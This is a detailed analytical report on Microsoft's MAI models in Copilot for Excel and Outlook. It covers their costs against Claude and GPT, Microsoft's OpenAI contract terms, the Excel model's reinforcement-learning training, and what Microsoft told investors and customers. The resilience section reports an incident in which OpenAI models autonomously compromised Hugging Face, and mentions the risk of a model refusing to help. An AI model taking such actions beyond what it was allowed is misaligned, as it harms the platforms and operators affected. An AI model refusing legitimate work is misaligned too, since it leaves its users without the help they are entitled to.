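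These are list prices. Microsoft's internal prices are not public, and it may have negotiated a discount from Anthropic. GitHub's *MAI-Code-1-Flash for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise* (2026) confirms that customers pay the provider's list price for the MAI model too. Microsoft's own cost is for chips, power and staff, and could be well below that price. Caching would also reduce both totals, because the harness often resends the same material and cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. If three quarters of the input came from the cache, the Opus total would fall to about $14, ignoring a small charge for storage, and the MAI total to about $2.30, so Opus would still cost about six times as much.

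The table also assumes that both models use the same number of tokens. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* describes training the model to answer simple requests briefly, but the effect in everyday use seems modest. Satya Nadella told investors in July that the model had lowered median token use in GitHub Copilot by 10%.

A cheap model can also become expensive if it gets things wrong. If users tried every prompt on the MAI model first and repeated the failures on Opus, Microsoft would still save money at the prices above unless they had to repeat more than 84% of their prompts. Users would give up on Copilot long before then, so their tolerance for bad answers is a tighter limit than the cost of repeated prompts.

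The Haiku column weakens the case for Microsoft building its own model. Most of the saving comes from using a small model instead of a large one, and Anthropic sells small models too. In June, MAI-Code-1-Flash was only about a fifth cheaper than Haiku 4.5 for this user. In August, GitHub (2026) announced a successor, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, with a list price 73% lower, and attributed the cut to improvements in the model and in how Microsoft runs it. But Anthropic cut its prices faster. At the prices in the November version of GitHub's *How model pricing works*, the same month of prompts would cost $1.16 with the new MAI model and $0.55 with Claude Haiku 5.5.

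If every MAI prompt in Bloomberg's story would otherwise have gone to Opus 4.8, Microsoft saved about 11.6 cents on each. At 99,000 prompts a week, the top of the range, the savings would be about $11,500 a week, or $600,000 a year, compared with Microsoft's revenue of $90 billion that quarter.

Microsoft can also protect its margin by charging heavy users more. GitHub Copilot moved to usage-based pricing in June, and Hood said its margins improved afterwards. Nadella told investors on Microsoft's April call that every product it sells per user would become a "per-user and usage business", and in July Microsoft began billing for use of Copilot Cowork. As Microsoft charges for more of Copilot this way, it has less need of cheap models to avoid a loss, though they would still let it lower prices or keep more profit.

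### Anthropic, the supplier Microsoft pays

Microsoft began paying for Claude because customers were complaining in the summer of 2025 that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, then one of Microsoft's presidents and now the head of Office and Copilot, proposed buying models from Anthropic. This account comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that summarises reporting by The Information.

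"At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna recalled. Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models at no extra cost, and Judson Althoff, its commercial chief, objected to the price. Lamanna won Nadella over with demonstrations in which Claude did better at the maths in Excel and made better-looking slides.

Microsoft's reliance on Anthropic then grew. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Microsoft had built Copilot Cowork in close collaboration with Anthropic. The partnership was awkward because Anthropic, now a supplier to Microsoft, had launched a similar product, Claude Cowork, in January. Microsoft's shares had fallen more than 14% since then, and investors feared that Anthropic would take Microsoft's customers.

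By October 2026, Microsoft was on course to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year to power Copilot, according to Parekh. Spread over 30 million seats, that is about $5.60 per seat each month, or 19% of the full $30 fee. For a customer with a 40% discount, it would be 31%. The amount that comes out of the fixed fee is probably lower, because some of the money presumably pays for Cowork, which Microsoft bills separately. But it is still much more than the MAI models could have saved in July.

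In a June interview with Bloomberg, Mustafa Suleyman called Anthropic "extremely expensive" and said Microsoft AI's goal was to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost". The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays* also reports his remark in the interview that many people inside Microsoft were spending millions of dollars on AI tokens. So the cost he wants to eliminate may include the AI that Microsoft's own engineers use, as well as Copilot.

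"Reduce" is believable, but "eliminate" is a stretch. Suleyman runs the division that makes the replacement models and was promoting seven of them that week, so he is likely to be optimistic. He also conceded that Anthropic was still several months ahead. In April, he had told Bloomberg that Microsoft aimed to reach the state of the art by 2027 (*Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027*, 2026). Even if it succeeds, Microsoft will have to pay Anthropic for as long as Excel users choose Claude from the menu.

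Microsoft also invests in Anthropic and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in the quarter to June. The gain exceeds a year of Copilot payments at the $2 billion rate, but it doesn't reduce the cost of answering each prompt.

Microsoft may be able to cut its Anthropic bill fastest by using OpenAI's models rather than MAI models. As OpenAI's models caught up with Claude during 2026, Lamanna had Copilot use them more for its agent mode, because Microsoft can run them for free. Lamanna's teams also built a router that picks the cheapest model able to do the job well. Such a router would send a prompt to an MAI model only if it were better or cheaper than both Claude and OpenAI's models.

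### OpenAI, whose models Microsoft can use through 2032

Microsoft's terms with OpenAI come from an agreement announced on October 28, 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and an amendment announced on April 27, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), ten weeks before Bloomberg's report. OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* gives the same terms for the amendment. Some terms of the 2025 agreement depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

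| | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, and exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Access for developers only on Azure until AGI, with some exceptions | Any cloud, though products normally ship first on Azure |
| Revenue share | Continues until an expert panel verifies AGI | Microsoft stops paying OpenAI. OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap |

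OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, up to a cap the companies haven't disclosed. These payments no longer depend on whether anyone has achieved AGI (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

The 2025 agreement also left Microsoft with rights to the models' weights (the numbers that training produces) and to the code for running and fine-tuning them. These rights let it run GPT models in its own data centres. On the April call, Nadella described the arrangement as "royalty free", and Hood said that what Microsoft gets from its partnerships is "free to us for a long time".

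The eventual end of Microsoft's discount on OpenAI's models doesn't explain why Microsoft would move spreadsheet prompts to a small model of its own in the summer of 2026. Ford was right to remark in the July 7 story that the clock was ticking on the discount, but it had about six and a half years left, until the end of 2032, and Microsoft would replace the small model many times before then. The discount had also just improved, because Microsoft had stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue in April.

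Ford's point is a stronger reason to build up Microsoft AI. A company can't start training leading models in 2032 and expect to have them that year, so Microsoft has good reason to use the years it has left to learn to do without OpenAI. Some of its rights also end sooner. Under the 2025 agreement, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasts until 2030 at the latest. The same agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and Suleyman's "superintelligence" team formed the following month.

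The loss of exclusivity gives Microsoft a more immediate reason to use its own models. Competitors can now offer OpenAI's models on their own clouds, so a Copilot that runs on those models is less distinctive. In April, Nadella named differentiation and lower costs as purposes of the MAI models.

In July, Microsoft arranged to send some Copilot prompts to OpenAI's own servers. Neither company has published what Microsoft pays for those, so they may not be entirely "free".

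Even when there is no fee, Microsoft needs chips to run the models, and in 2026 it didn't have enough to meet demand for Azure. Hood told investors in April that the tension between Microsoft's own products and Azure's customers would persist. If a smaller model can answer an Excel prompt with less computing, Microsoft can sell the capacity this frees. In July, Hood said such gains were "quickly monetized".

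That is a good argument for small models, but OpenAI makes those too. In June, GitHub listed GPT-5.4 mini at the same prices as MAI-Code-1-Flash, and GPT-5.4 nano at less than a third of those prices. Microsoft could have run either under its licence. List prices are a poor guide to computing costs, so the MAI model may still have been cheaper to run. If it wasn't, Microsoft must have preferred it to a small OpenAI model because it did the work better or gave Microsoft more control.

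### Savings on voices and pictures

The largest savings Microsoft has claimed for MAI models are in other products. On the July call, Nadella said MAI-Voice-2-Flash had reduced GPU costs by 89% in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for sales and customer service. He also said MAI-Image-2.5 had reduced them by up to 84% in PowerPoint.

Applying these percentages to Excel would be a mistake. Generating speech or a picture is a narrow job that a specialised model can do without the knowledge and reasoning of a large language model, while an Excel prompt might need anything from one line of text to ten rounds of code. We also don't know which models Microsoft was comparing against. If the 89% saving came from replacing an old or inefficient speech model, it wouldn't help us estimate the saving from replacing GPT-5.6. The "up to 84%" figure for pictures is the best case, so the usual saving was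 presumably smaller.

For Excel itself, Nadella said only that the MAI model had "significantly lower cost", with no percentage.

A better comparison is Microsoft's security software, where a small MAI model also shares the work with a large one. Nadella said MAI-Cyber-1-Flash handled 90% of the tasks and a frontier model handled the rest. The system cost half as much as using Anthropic's Mythos model. If every task had been the same size, moving 90% of them to a much cheaper model should have saved far more than half. The remaining tasks were probably the long, difficult ones, or the system used extra tokens to coordinate its agents. The same could easily happen in Excel. If MAI models handle the simple requests and leave complex ones, such as ten-sheet budgets, to Claude or GPT, Microsoft's bill will fall by a much smaller percentage than the share of prompts it moves.

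### Resilience, bargaining power and the cost of training

Nadella's other argument for using several models is resilience. In July, he told investors that if a model goes away, "you can't be left high and dry". He was talking about cybersecurity but extended the point to office work. CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* connects the comment to an incident in which OpenAI models had autonomously compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nadella concluded from the incident that a company might need one model to repair the damage another had done, and couldn't risk depending on a model that refused to help.

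Suppliers' models sometimes become unavailable. Anthropic reportedly had to disable Claude Fable 5 in June because of US export controls. Another risk, which Lamanna called "model monogamy," develops more slowly. Engineers who build a product around one model come to depend on how it behaves, and then find it hard to switch.

Resilience is a fairly weak reason for Microsoft to train a new model for spreadsheets, because it already had two suppliers for Excel and holds a licence to run one supplier's models itself. If Claude became unavailable, Copilot could use GPT. A small MAI model would be a useful third option for everyday requests but a poor substitute for either supplier on hard ones. Resilience is a good reason to keep the harness separate from the model, which Microsoft already does.

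Bargaining power may matter more. Microsoft can push Anthropic for a lower price more convincingly if it can move prompts elsewhere, and a trial with tens of thousands of prompts a week would be enough to show that the switch works. This is an inference, since Microsoft's executives haven't publicly given this reason, and they would gain little by doing so. OpenAI's models already give Microsoft much of this leverage, so the MAI models add to it mainly on the simple, high-volume prompts where they are good enough.

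But Microsoft has to pay to train its own models. Semafor described training very large models from scratch as prohibitively expensive for most companies. MAI-Code-1-Flash is much smaller, but training it still took a lot of work. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1 Flash Model Card*, one phase of training used about 2 million artificial tasks. Another used more than 150,000 simulated environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Microsoft hasn't published the cost. Its operating expenses rose 10% in the quarter to June, which Hood attributed to computing for research, talent and data, but those expenses cover far more than the MAI models.

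Suppose, for illustration, that training and maintaining the Excel model cost $100 million. At a saving of 11.6 cents per prompt, Microsoft would need to move about 860 million prompts from Opus to break even. That would take nearly 170 years at 99,000 prompts a week, or about seven months at 30 million a week. The investment makes sense only if Microsoft expects to move a large share of Copilot's prompts or can spread the cost over other products.

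It can already do the second of these, because the Excel model came from a coding model that millions of developers have used in GitHub Copilot. But each version has little time to earn back its cost. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash arrived about ten weeks after the original, and in November Microsoft AI announced another group in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

Microsoft can limit the expense by not trying to build the leading models. *Dans la course à l'IA, Microsoft ne voit aucun inconvénient* (Claessens, 2026) reports that Nadella is content for Microsoft's models to be about six months behind its rivals' if they cost a fraction of the price. That could work well for tidying a table or shortening an email, where last spring's best model was already good enough. But being behind also means Microsoft will still need OpenAI or Anthropic for the hardest prompts, which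 cost the most.

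## Which MAI model worked in Excel, and was it as good as GPT-5.6?

The MAI model in Excel was a version of MAI-Code-1-Flash, Microsoft's small coding model, that Microsoft AI had trained further on spreadsheet work. It may well have been as good as GPT-5.6 at simple, common requests, but Microsoft hasn't published enough to show it. Nothing suggests it could match GPT-5.6 on hard requests.

Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from a post Microsoft AI published on July 23, 2026, 16 days after Bloomberg's story. The Excel model has no public name of its own, and CRN simply called it MAI-Code-1-Flash. Microsoft AI didn't say when the model was added to Excel. It is probably the model Bloomberg's source described, but that is an inference.

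### How Microsoft AI trained the model

Microsoft AI built the Excel model in stages. According to its model card for MAI-Code-1-Flash, it started with a partly trained copy of MAI-Thinking-1, its large reasoning model. Microsoft's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Model Card* describes the successor's starting point as "compressed" to 5 billion active parameters, so Microsoft AI probably shrank the earlier copy in the same way. It then trained the smaller model on programming tasks inside GitHub Copilot's harness. Finally, it continued training in Excel from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights.

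That last stage was reinforcement learning in an Excel "environment", a practice version of the program, where a grader scored the model's attempts. Microsoft AI calls this repeated training and measurement "hill-climbing". Its diagram of the Excel loop has four steps (action, review, execute and update), but it hasn't published the tasks or the grader's rules, so the example below is only a plausible version.

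Suppose a workbook has 400 rows of orders, each with a date, a region and an amount, and the task is to add a table of second-quarter sales by region. The amount for one order from the West, $1,250, is stored as text instead of a number, a common problem when people paste data from another program. The correct total for the West is $48,250.

1. The model reads the task and a description of the workbook, then makes three separate attempts by writing code.
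2. The harness runs each attempt on a fresh copy of the workbook. The first uses SUMIFS, Excel's function for adding up numbers that meet certain conditions. SUMIFS skips the text entry, so the West comes to $47,000, and Excel shows no error. The second attempt turns the text into a number first and gets $48,250. The third gets the right totals too, but pastes them in as fixed numbers.
3. The grader compares the totals with the known answer. It then changes one order to see whether the table updates. It gives the attempts 0.2, 1.0 and 0.6.
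4. The training software adjusts the model's weights. A common method compares each score with the average, which is 0.6 here. The steps in the second attempt become more likely and those in the first become less likely. The third attempt is exactly average, so it has no effect.

One round changes the model very slightly. Over thousands of tasks, it should become more likely to check for numbers stored as text and to leave live formulas in the spreadsheet.

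The grader's rules matter as much as the tasks. If this grader had checked only the totals, the third attempt would have scored as well as the second. Training would then have encouraged tables that become incorrect when someone corrects an order.

It is hard to tell how much the Excel training helped. The post has one chart of scores, which Microsoft AI introduces as progress on Excel evaluations. But the chart's alt text, the description for people who can't see it, labels the scores as pass rates on SWE-Bench, a family of coding tests. The scores rise from below 72% to 86%, and the low end fits the 71.6% that MAI-Code-1-Flash scored in June on one of those tests, SWE-Bench Verified. Either the chart shows coding results, or the alt text is wrong and the 86% comes from a spreadsheet test that Microsoft AI hasn't named.

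### Why skill at coding might carry over to spreadsheets

A formula is a small program, and a big workbook is like a software project in that its parts depend on one another. Fixing a wrong total on a summary sheet may mean tracing it back through three other sheets, much as a programmer traces a bug through several files. Both jobs also involve trying a change, reading the result and correcting it. A model trained extensively to do this in code might need only modest extra training to do it in Excel.

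MAI-Code-1-Flash had some useful skills besides programming. According to its model card, it scored 75.0 on IF Bench, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 46.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On τ²-Bench, a test of using software tools to deal with telecom problems, it scored 71.7, compared with Haiku's 54.7.

The case for transfer is weaker when the result has to look right. On Artifacts Bench, a test of visual coding, MAI-Code-1-Flash scored 36.4 to Haiku's 36.6. The model also takes only text as input. If the Excel version has the same limit, it can't see whether the labels overlap in a chart it has made. Practice at programming also doesn't teach a model much about how an accountant lays out a cash-flow forecast. It would have to learn that elsewhere, perhaps in the Excel training.

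Microsoft AI described Excel as a test of whether the model's abilities could transfer beyond coding. Testing this properly would require giving the same Excel training to a similar model that had skipped the coding stage, then comparing the two. Microsoft AI hasn't published such a comparison, so it's unclear how much the coding stage contributed.

### What Microsoft AI claimed

Microsoft AI wrote that the model's quality was "on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks". It based this on "user feedback from production traffic", meaning the reactions of people using the live product. Six days later, Suleyman (2026), in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, called the performance "comparable" for common tasks, and Satya Nadella repeated the claim to investors.

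Microsoft AI claimed only a tie with GPT-5.6, and only on the most common tasks. Some of the coverage went further. *Microsoft launches new in-house AI models it says cut costs* has a subheading about a strategy that "lets small models beat GPT-5.6 in Excel".

Microsoft AI also didn't specify which GPT-5.6 it meant. OpenAI offers more than one version, including Sol and Luna, and Microsoft has compared Luna with small coding models. Matching the strongest version would be much more impressive than matching a light one.

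The post's other main claim is that Microsoft can run the Excel model on Nvidia's H100 and A100 chips, so it doesn't need the latest ones. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022.

The Excel model's size makes it believable that it can run on old chips. If it has the same 137 billion parameters as its parent, and each takes up one byte of memory, it needs about 137 gigabytes. Two 80-gigabyte chips could hold it, with a little room left for the user's workbook. MAI-Thinking-1, with about a trillion parameters, would need 13. This matters because Microsoft is short of new chips, but Microsoft AI wrote only that the model "can" run on old ones. It didn't reveal how much of the Excel traffic the old chips were handling.

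The post also didn't put a number on the savings in Excel. At Build, Microsoft AI had claimed an advantage of up to tenfold over GPT-5.4, but this was a projection, according to a footnote in the keynote transcript. Microsoft AI had estimated output tokens per dollar from OpenAI's public prices and from MAI prices scaled for model size. The estimate doesn't account for how many tokens each model needs to finish a task. If the MAI model needed twice as many, a tenfold advantage would shrink to fivefold.

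### What the GitHub Copilot results add

The post has more numbers for GitHub Copilot, where programmers accepted about 10% more of MAI-Code-1-Flash's code than of the code from GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. Programmers using MAI-Code-1-Flash were also 6% more likely to come back than those using GPT-5.4 Mini, and 11% more likely than those using Haiku. These results are for the Excel model's parent and a different group of users, so they don't directly measure how well the Excel model handles spreadsheets.

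*MAI-Code-1-Flash* (Xu, 2026) gives fuller results, using data from June 2 to July 24. The table compares three other models with MAI-Code-1-Flash among programmers who had chosen their own model. A commit is when a programmer saves finished work to the project's history.

| Compared with MAI-Code-1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that users accepted | 10% lower | 7% lower | 4% higher |
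| AI code that survived to the commit | 8% lower | 8% lower | 3% higher |
| Tokens per turn | 10% lower | 7% higher | 67% higher |
| Turns before a commit | 28% higher | 17% higher | 17% higher |

The last column is the most useful for judging the Excel claim. Microsoft AI had trained the parent model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, for coding, but GPT-5.6 Luna wrote slightly better code while using far more tokens.

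If the Excel model equals GPT-5.6, either the spreadsheet training closed that gap or the most common tasks are so easy that both models usually succeed. The second explanation seems more likely. It would make the result less impressive but just as useful to Microsoft, which has no reason to use GPT-5.6 to sort a column if a cheaper model does it equally well.

Xu also reported an A/B test in which the software assigned the models, so the users and tasks in each group should have been similar. The figures on how many programmers came back are from this test. Haiku used 11% more tokens than MAI-Code-1-Flash in the test, but 10% fewer in the table. One measure is a total and the other is per turn, but anyone who saw only one of them could be misled about which model was more economical.

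Microsoft could run the same kind of test in Excel, where the Auto setting already chooses the model for many users. It may have done so, but the July 23 post doesn't include results from such a test.

### Does user feedback show that the two models were equal?

Microsoft AI didn't publish the number of ratings, how users gave them or which tasks it counted as common. It has been more open about other models. For example, its June chart comparing MAI-Voice-2 with the previous voice model gives the number of listening tests as 2,500.

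The number matters because small samples can hide real differences. Suppose Microsoft had 500 ratings for each model, and users approved of about 80% of the answers from both. The usual margin of error for the gap between them is:

- Standard error: √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points
- 95% margin: 1.96 × 2.5 ≈ 5 percentage points

A gap of up to about 5 points could therefore be due to chance. If GPT-5.6 really satisfied users 80% of the time and the MAI model 76%, a sample this small would often not show a clear difference. To rule out a gap of more than 2 points, Microsoft would need at least 3,000 ratings for each model.

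Microsoft may not have had that many ratings. GPT-5.6 had been in Copilot for only two weeks when the post came out. At the rate Bloomberg reported, MAI models would have answered 40,000 to 198,000 Excel and Outlook prompts in that time. If users rated 1% of the answers, which is a guess, Microsoft would have had roughly 400 to 2,000 ratings. The margin of error would be about 5.5 points with 400 ratings and about 2.5 with 2,000. Microsoft may have been sending the model many more prompts by then, which would make the margin smaller.

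Even with a huge sample, the ratings would be hard to compare if the two models were answering different prompts. Nadella wrote that Microsoft was beginning to send traffic to MAI "whenever our models match or outperform frontier alternatives", according to *Microsoft launches new in-house AI models it says cut costs*. That is a sensible way to run a product, but it means the MAI model gets the prompts it is good at.

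Suppose users approve of 90% of GPT-5.6's answers to easy prompts and 60% of its answers to hard ones, and a fifth of its prompts are hard. Its average approval rate is 84%. The MAI model gets only easy prompts, and users approve of 85% of its answers. It looks slightly better than GPT-5.6, even though it is 5 points worse on easy prompts.

Comparing only the most common tasks would reduce this distortion but not eliminate it, because the same task can vary in difficulty. "Make a chart" is surely a common task, and it could involve ten tidy rows or ten messy sheets.

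User feedback is also a poor measure of accuracy. The wrong total of $47,000 in the earlier example looks reasonable, and a user in a hurry might give it a thumbs-up. If the smaller model makes more such mistakes, most of them could go unnoticed in the ratings. But people on the Auto setting probably didn't know which company's model had answered, so a preference for OpenAI or against Microsoft is unlikely to have affected the ratings much.

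Microsoft's *AI at Work Roadmap* dates GPT-5.6's arrival in Copilot to two days after Bloomberg published its story, so the models MAI had displaced by then were older ones. Microsoft AI hasn't published a comparison with those models in Excel. A model that could match GPT-5.6 could probably match them on simple work, but users who lost Claude in early July might have noticed a difference that a comparison with GPT-5.6 wouldn't show.

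An independent test would settle much of this, but none appears to be public. One would be hard to run because users can't select the Excel model from the menu. An outsider could run a hundred spreadsheet tasks through Auto and still not know which answers came from the MAI model. Microsoft could help by publishing scores on a well-known spreadsheet test, but it gave neither names nor scores for the benchmarks it cited at Build. The model card for MAI-Code-1-Flash lists no spreadsheet test.

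The claim is still more likely to be roughly right than badly wrong, at least for easy requests. Microsoft had the data and would have risked annoying paying customers by giving them a clearly worse model. Its wording was also modest for a company promoting its own product. But Microsoft hasn't shown which tasks "most common" covers. If it means only formatting, sorting and simple formulas, the model could be on par with GPT-5.6 at those and still be useless for finding the mistake in a ten-sheet budget.

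### Was an MAI model answering prompts in Outlook too?

The two July 23 posts differ on Outlook. Microsoft AI wrote that it was "currently extending" its training method to products including Outlook, Copilot Chat and PowerPoint. According to ITPro, Nadella listed Outlook among the products where Microsoft had already piloted MAI models, which is closer to Bloomberg's account.

Most likely, a general MAI model was answering some Outlook prompts while Microsoft AI trained a specialized one. PowerPoint is on the same list of products still to come, yet MAI models had been generating pictures there since the spring, so a product on that list could already have been using MAI models. A general model could also handle many email requests without special training, since summarizing a thread doesn't require dozens of tools, as editing a workbook does.

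Another possibility is that Microsoft was already testing an early version of the specialised Outlook model on a small number of users, and that Microsoft AI didn't want to present it as finished. This fits the word "piloted". Bloomberg's source could also have been wrong about Outlook, but that is hard to reconcile with Nadella's post.

Suleyman's July 29 article describes MAI models working in Excel, PowerPoint, OneDrive and several other products. The text doesn't mention Outlook, though the picture at the top includes a mail icon.

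The comparison with GPT-5.6 covers only Excel. Microsoft AI's July 23 post includes no rating, test score or cost for an MAI model's work on email, so the Outlook part of Bloomberg's story came with no evidence of how well the models performed.

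## What has Microsoft told investors and customers since?

Microsoft has told investors that an MAI model works in Excel at a much lower cost than GPT-5.6. It hasn't published how many prompts the model answers, and it made no claim about MAI models in Outlook on either of its two earnings calls since Bloomberg's story. Microsoft has told customers less than it has told investors. Excel users can avoid the MAI model by picking another from the menu, but Outlook users can't, and administrators don't appear to have a setting that turns it off.

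### The July 29 earnings call

Satya Nadella said in his only sentence about Excel that MAI-Code-1-Flash was delivering "comparable quality to GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks" at "significantly lower cost", according to Microsoft's transcript.

Nadella's statement adds almost nothing to Microsoft AI's July 23 post, but it carries more weight because he made it to investors. Executives can be taken to court for misleading investors about facts. Nadella was describing what the model already did, so the usual warning about predictions at the start of the call doesn't cover his statement. But "comparable", "most common" and "significantly" are so vague that the statement would be hard to prove false.

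The statement confirms Bloomberg's report that an MAI model was answering real prompts in Excel. It also supports Brody Ford's view of the motive, since Nadella presented Excel as an example of getting similar results for less money. But investors didn't learn how many prompts the model answered, when it started, or whether those prompts would otherwise have gone to OpenAI's models or Claude. Nadella also didn't mention Outlook, which he had listed among the pilots in a post six days earlier.

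UBS analyst Karl Keirstead asked how Microsoft would benefit if customers moved to open and custom models, given its ties to the leading labs. Nadella answered that companies should keep the harness separate from the model so they can swap any model at any time, and that Microsoft had built Copilot this way. If so, Microsoft could quickly raise the MAI model's share of Excel prompts to half or cut it to zero, so Bloomberg's figure could have been out of date within days.

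Nadella also said that user satisfaction with Copilot had doubled over three quarters. MAI's text models can't have contributed much to that increase, because they were answering too few prompts to affect the average.

### The October 28 earnings call

Three months later, Nadella told investors that 90% of Copilot queries use Auto, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

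Auto is presumably the only way to reach an MAI model in Excel. If the same is true across Copilot, MAI's share of prompts could be anything up to 90%. Suppose again that each of the 30 million paid seats sends one prompt a week in Excel or Outlook, and that 90% of those prompts already went through Auto in July. Microsoft could then have sent 27 million prompts a week to whichever model it liked. On Bloomberg's figures, it sent between one in 270 and one in 1,350 of them to MAI models. In that case, the number was small because of how Microsoft routed prompts, not because users insisted on GPT or Claude.

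The share of Excel prompts that use Auto may be lower than 90%, because the average probably includes apps like Outlook that have no menu. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how much people like Auto, since most people leave most software on its default setting.

Nadella also set a target for MAI models to offer capabilities comparable to the leading models within three to six months of those models' release, at a fraction of the training cost. GPT-5.6 reached Copilot on July 9, so on that schedule an MAI model should match it on both easy and hard requests by about early January 2027. But OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol was in Copilot by late September. Even if Microsoft meets the target every time, its models will still be a few months behind, and it will still want its suppliers' models for the hardest work.

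He gave usage figures for two other MAI models:

- **Security.** MAI-Cyber ran more than 40% of the scans in Microsoft's AI tool for finding flaws in code, at an 18% lower cost per scan.
- **Programming.** MAI's small coding model had 3 million users in GitHub Copilot in the previous month. That is 6% of the 50 million users Microsoft had reported for GitHub Copilot in July, though the larger number may include people who rarely use it.

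Microsoft gave no such figure for Excel or Outlook. If MAI models had been answering 40% of the prompts there, that would be 12 million a week, assuming one prompt per seat, or at least 120 times what Bloomberg reported. Nadella would very likely have mentioned it. Gabriela Borges of Goldman Sachs asked how the mix of tokens would change between the leading models, MAI and customers' own models, but Nadella didn't give a share for any of them. Companies tend to publish favorable numbers, so MAI's share in Office was probably still modest in October.

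The 18% figure is also a reason for caution about "significantly lower cost" in Excel. In July, Nadella had said Microsoft's MAI security system cost half as much as one of Anthropic's models. The two figures may use different baselines, but savings in everyday use can be much smaller than those announced.

Even if MAI's share has grown, it may not keep growing. Nadella told Borges that a customer might start with a leading model, move to an open or MAI model, and return to a leading model for a few months when a new one comes out. He described Unilever making the second step by switching to an MAI model trained on records of its own system's work. If Microsoft treats Excel the same way, MAI's share will rise and fall with each release.

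Copilot was also growing, with daily users up nearly 50% in the quarter. If prompts rose at the same rate, MAI models would have needed to answer about 30,000 to 150,000 prompts a week to keep their July share.

### The Ignite announcements on November 17

Microsoft AI released seven more models at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference for business customers. They included MAI Code 2 and the smaller MAI Code 2 Flash. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reported that both coding models were available on GitHub and that Microsoft had added its new MAI models to Foundry, its platform for companies that build their own AI software.

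Microsoft AI made its first Excel model from a coding model and could do the same with these two models. Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced an Excel version of either one or disclosed which version Excel uses now.

Microsoft AI claimed that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. Opus 5.5 was in Copilot by September 23, so by Microsoft AI's own figures, which cover only code, Microsoft got close in about two months, ahead of Nadella's schedule.

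The same claims also allow a comparison between the two suppliers. If Microsoft AI used the same test and the same kind of price in both, then:

- Price of Opus 5.5 relative to GPT-6.1 Sol: 0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8 times
- Quality of Opus 5.5 relative to GPT-6.1 Sol: 0.98 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 1.02, or about 2% better

A router that takes cost into account would rarely choose a model that costs eight times as much for a 2% gain. Microsoft's real costs differ from list prices, but they favour OpenAI's models even more because Microsoft licenses them for free. Auto could therefore reduce Claude's use more than GPT's, whether or not the MAI models improve.

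*Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026), Microsoft's main Ignite post about Copilot, presents Auto as the normal way to work. Auto picks the model and the amount of effort, and the single request box on Home, Copilot's new start page, runs on Auto. Employees can still select OpenAI or Anthropic models manually if their organisation allows it. Spataro doesn't list MAI models as a choice.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint* that customers could now use those three programs inside Copilot. More spreadsheet work may therefore begin in Home, where Auto chooses the model. That would give Microsoft more prompts it could send to MAI models, but no later figure for the share of prompts they answer appears to be public.

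### How Bloomberg's claims have held up

| Claim in Bloomberg's story | What Microsoft has said since | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MAI models were answering prompts in Excel | Nadella told investors about one on July 29 | Confirmed |
| They were also answering prompts in Outlook | Nadella listed Outlook as a pilot on July 23, but made no such claim on either call | Partly confirmed |
| They were completing tens of thousands of prompts a week | No figure | Unconfirmed, and probably out of date |
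| The apps had relied more heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic | No breakdown, though both companies still supply the models that users can pick | Very likely true |
| Microsoft wanted to cut costs | Nadella cited "significantly lower cost" in Excel | Confirmed as a motive |
| A Microsoft model would take over transcription in Teams within months | Nadella's example in October was Dragon Copilot, a product for doctors | Unconfirmed |

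### Can customers see, choose or exclude an MAI model?

Excel users should be able to avoid sending a prompt to the MAI model by picking any named model on Microsoft's menu, which lists only OpenAI and Anthropic models. Outlook users can't do this because, according to UAB's guide, Outlook has no such menu.

In GitHub Copilot, by contrast, programmers can select Microsoft's coding model by name and look up its price, so Microsoft has no general policy of hiding MAI models from users.

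Seeing which model answered is harder. Microsoft's documentation on Anthropic mentions indicators in Copilot's interface, apparently to show when Claude is in use, but there doesn't seem to be an equivalent for MAI. Even people who follow Copilot closely could miss the change. On September 23, rquickenden (2026) wrote in *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* that Microsoft's own models were "coming soon", although Nadella had told investors eight weeks earlier that one was already working in Excel. rquickenden may have meant that users would soon be able to select one, but a reader would not have guessed that Auto might already be using it.

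Administrators have more control, but only over outside companies. They can turn providers such as Anthropic and xAI on or off for their whole organisation, and in the spring Microsoft announced that they would also be able to limit a provider to particular users or groups. In July, Microsoft added a similar switch for models that OpenAI runs on its own servers. The switch doesn't affect the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs in Azure, and turning it off may make some Copilot features unavailable.

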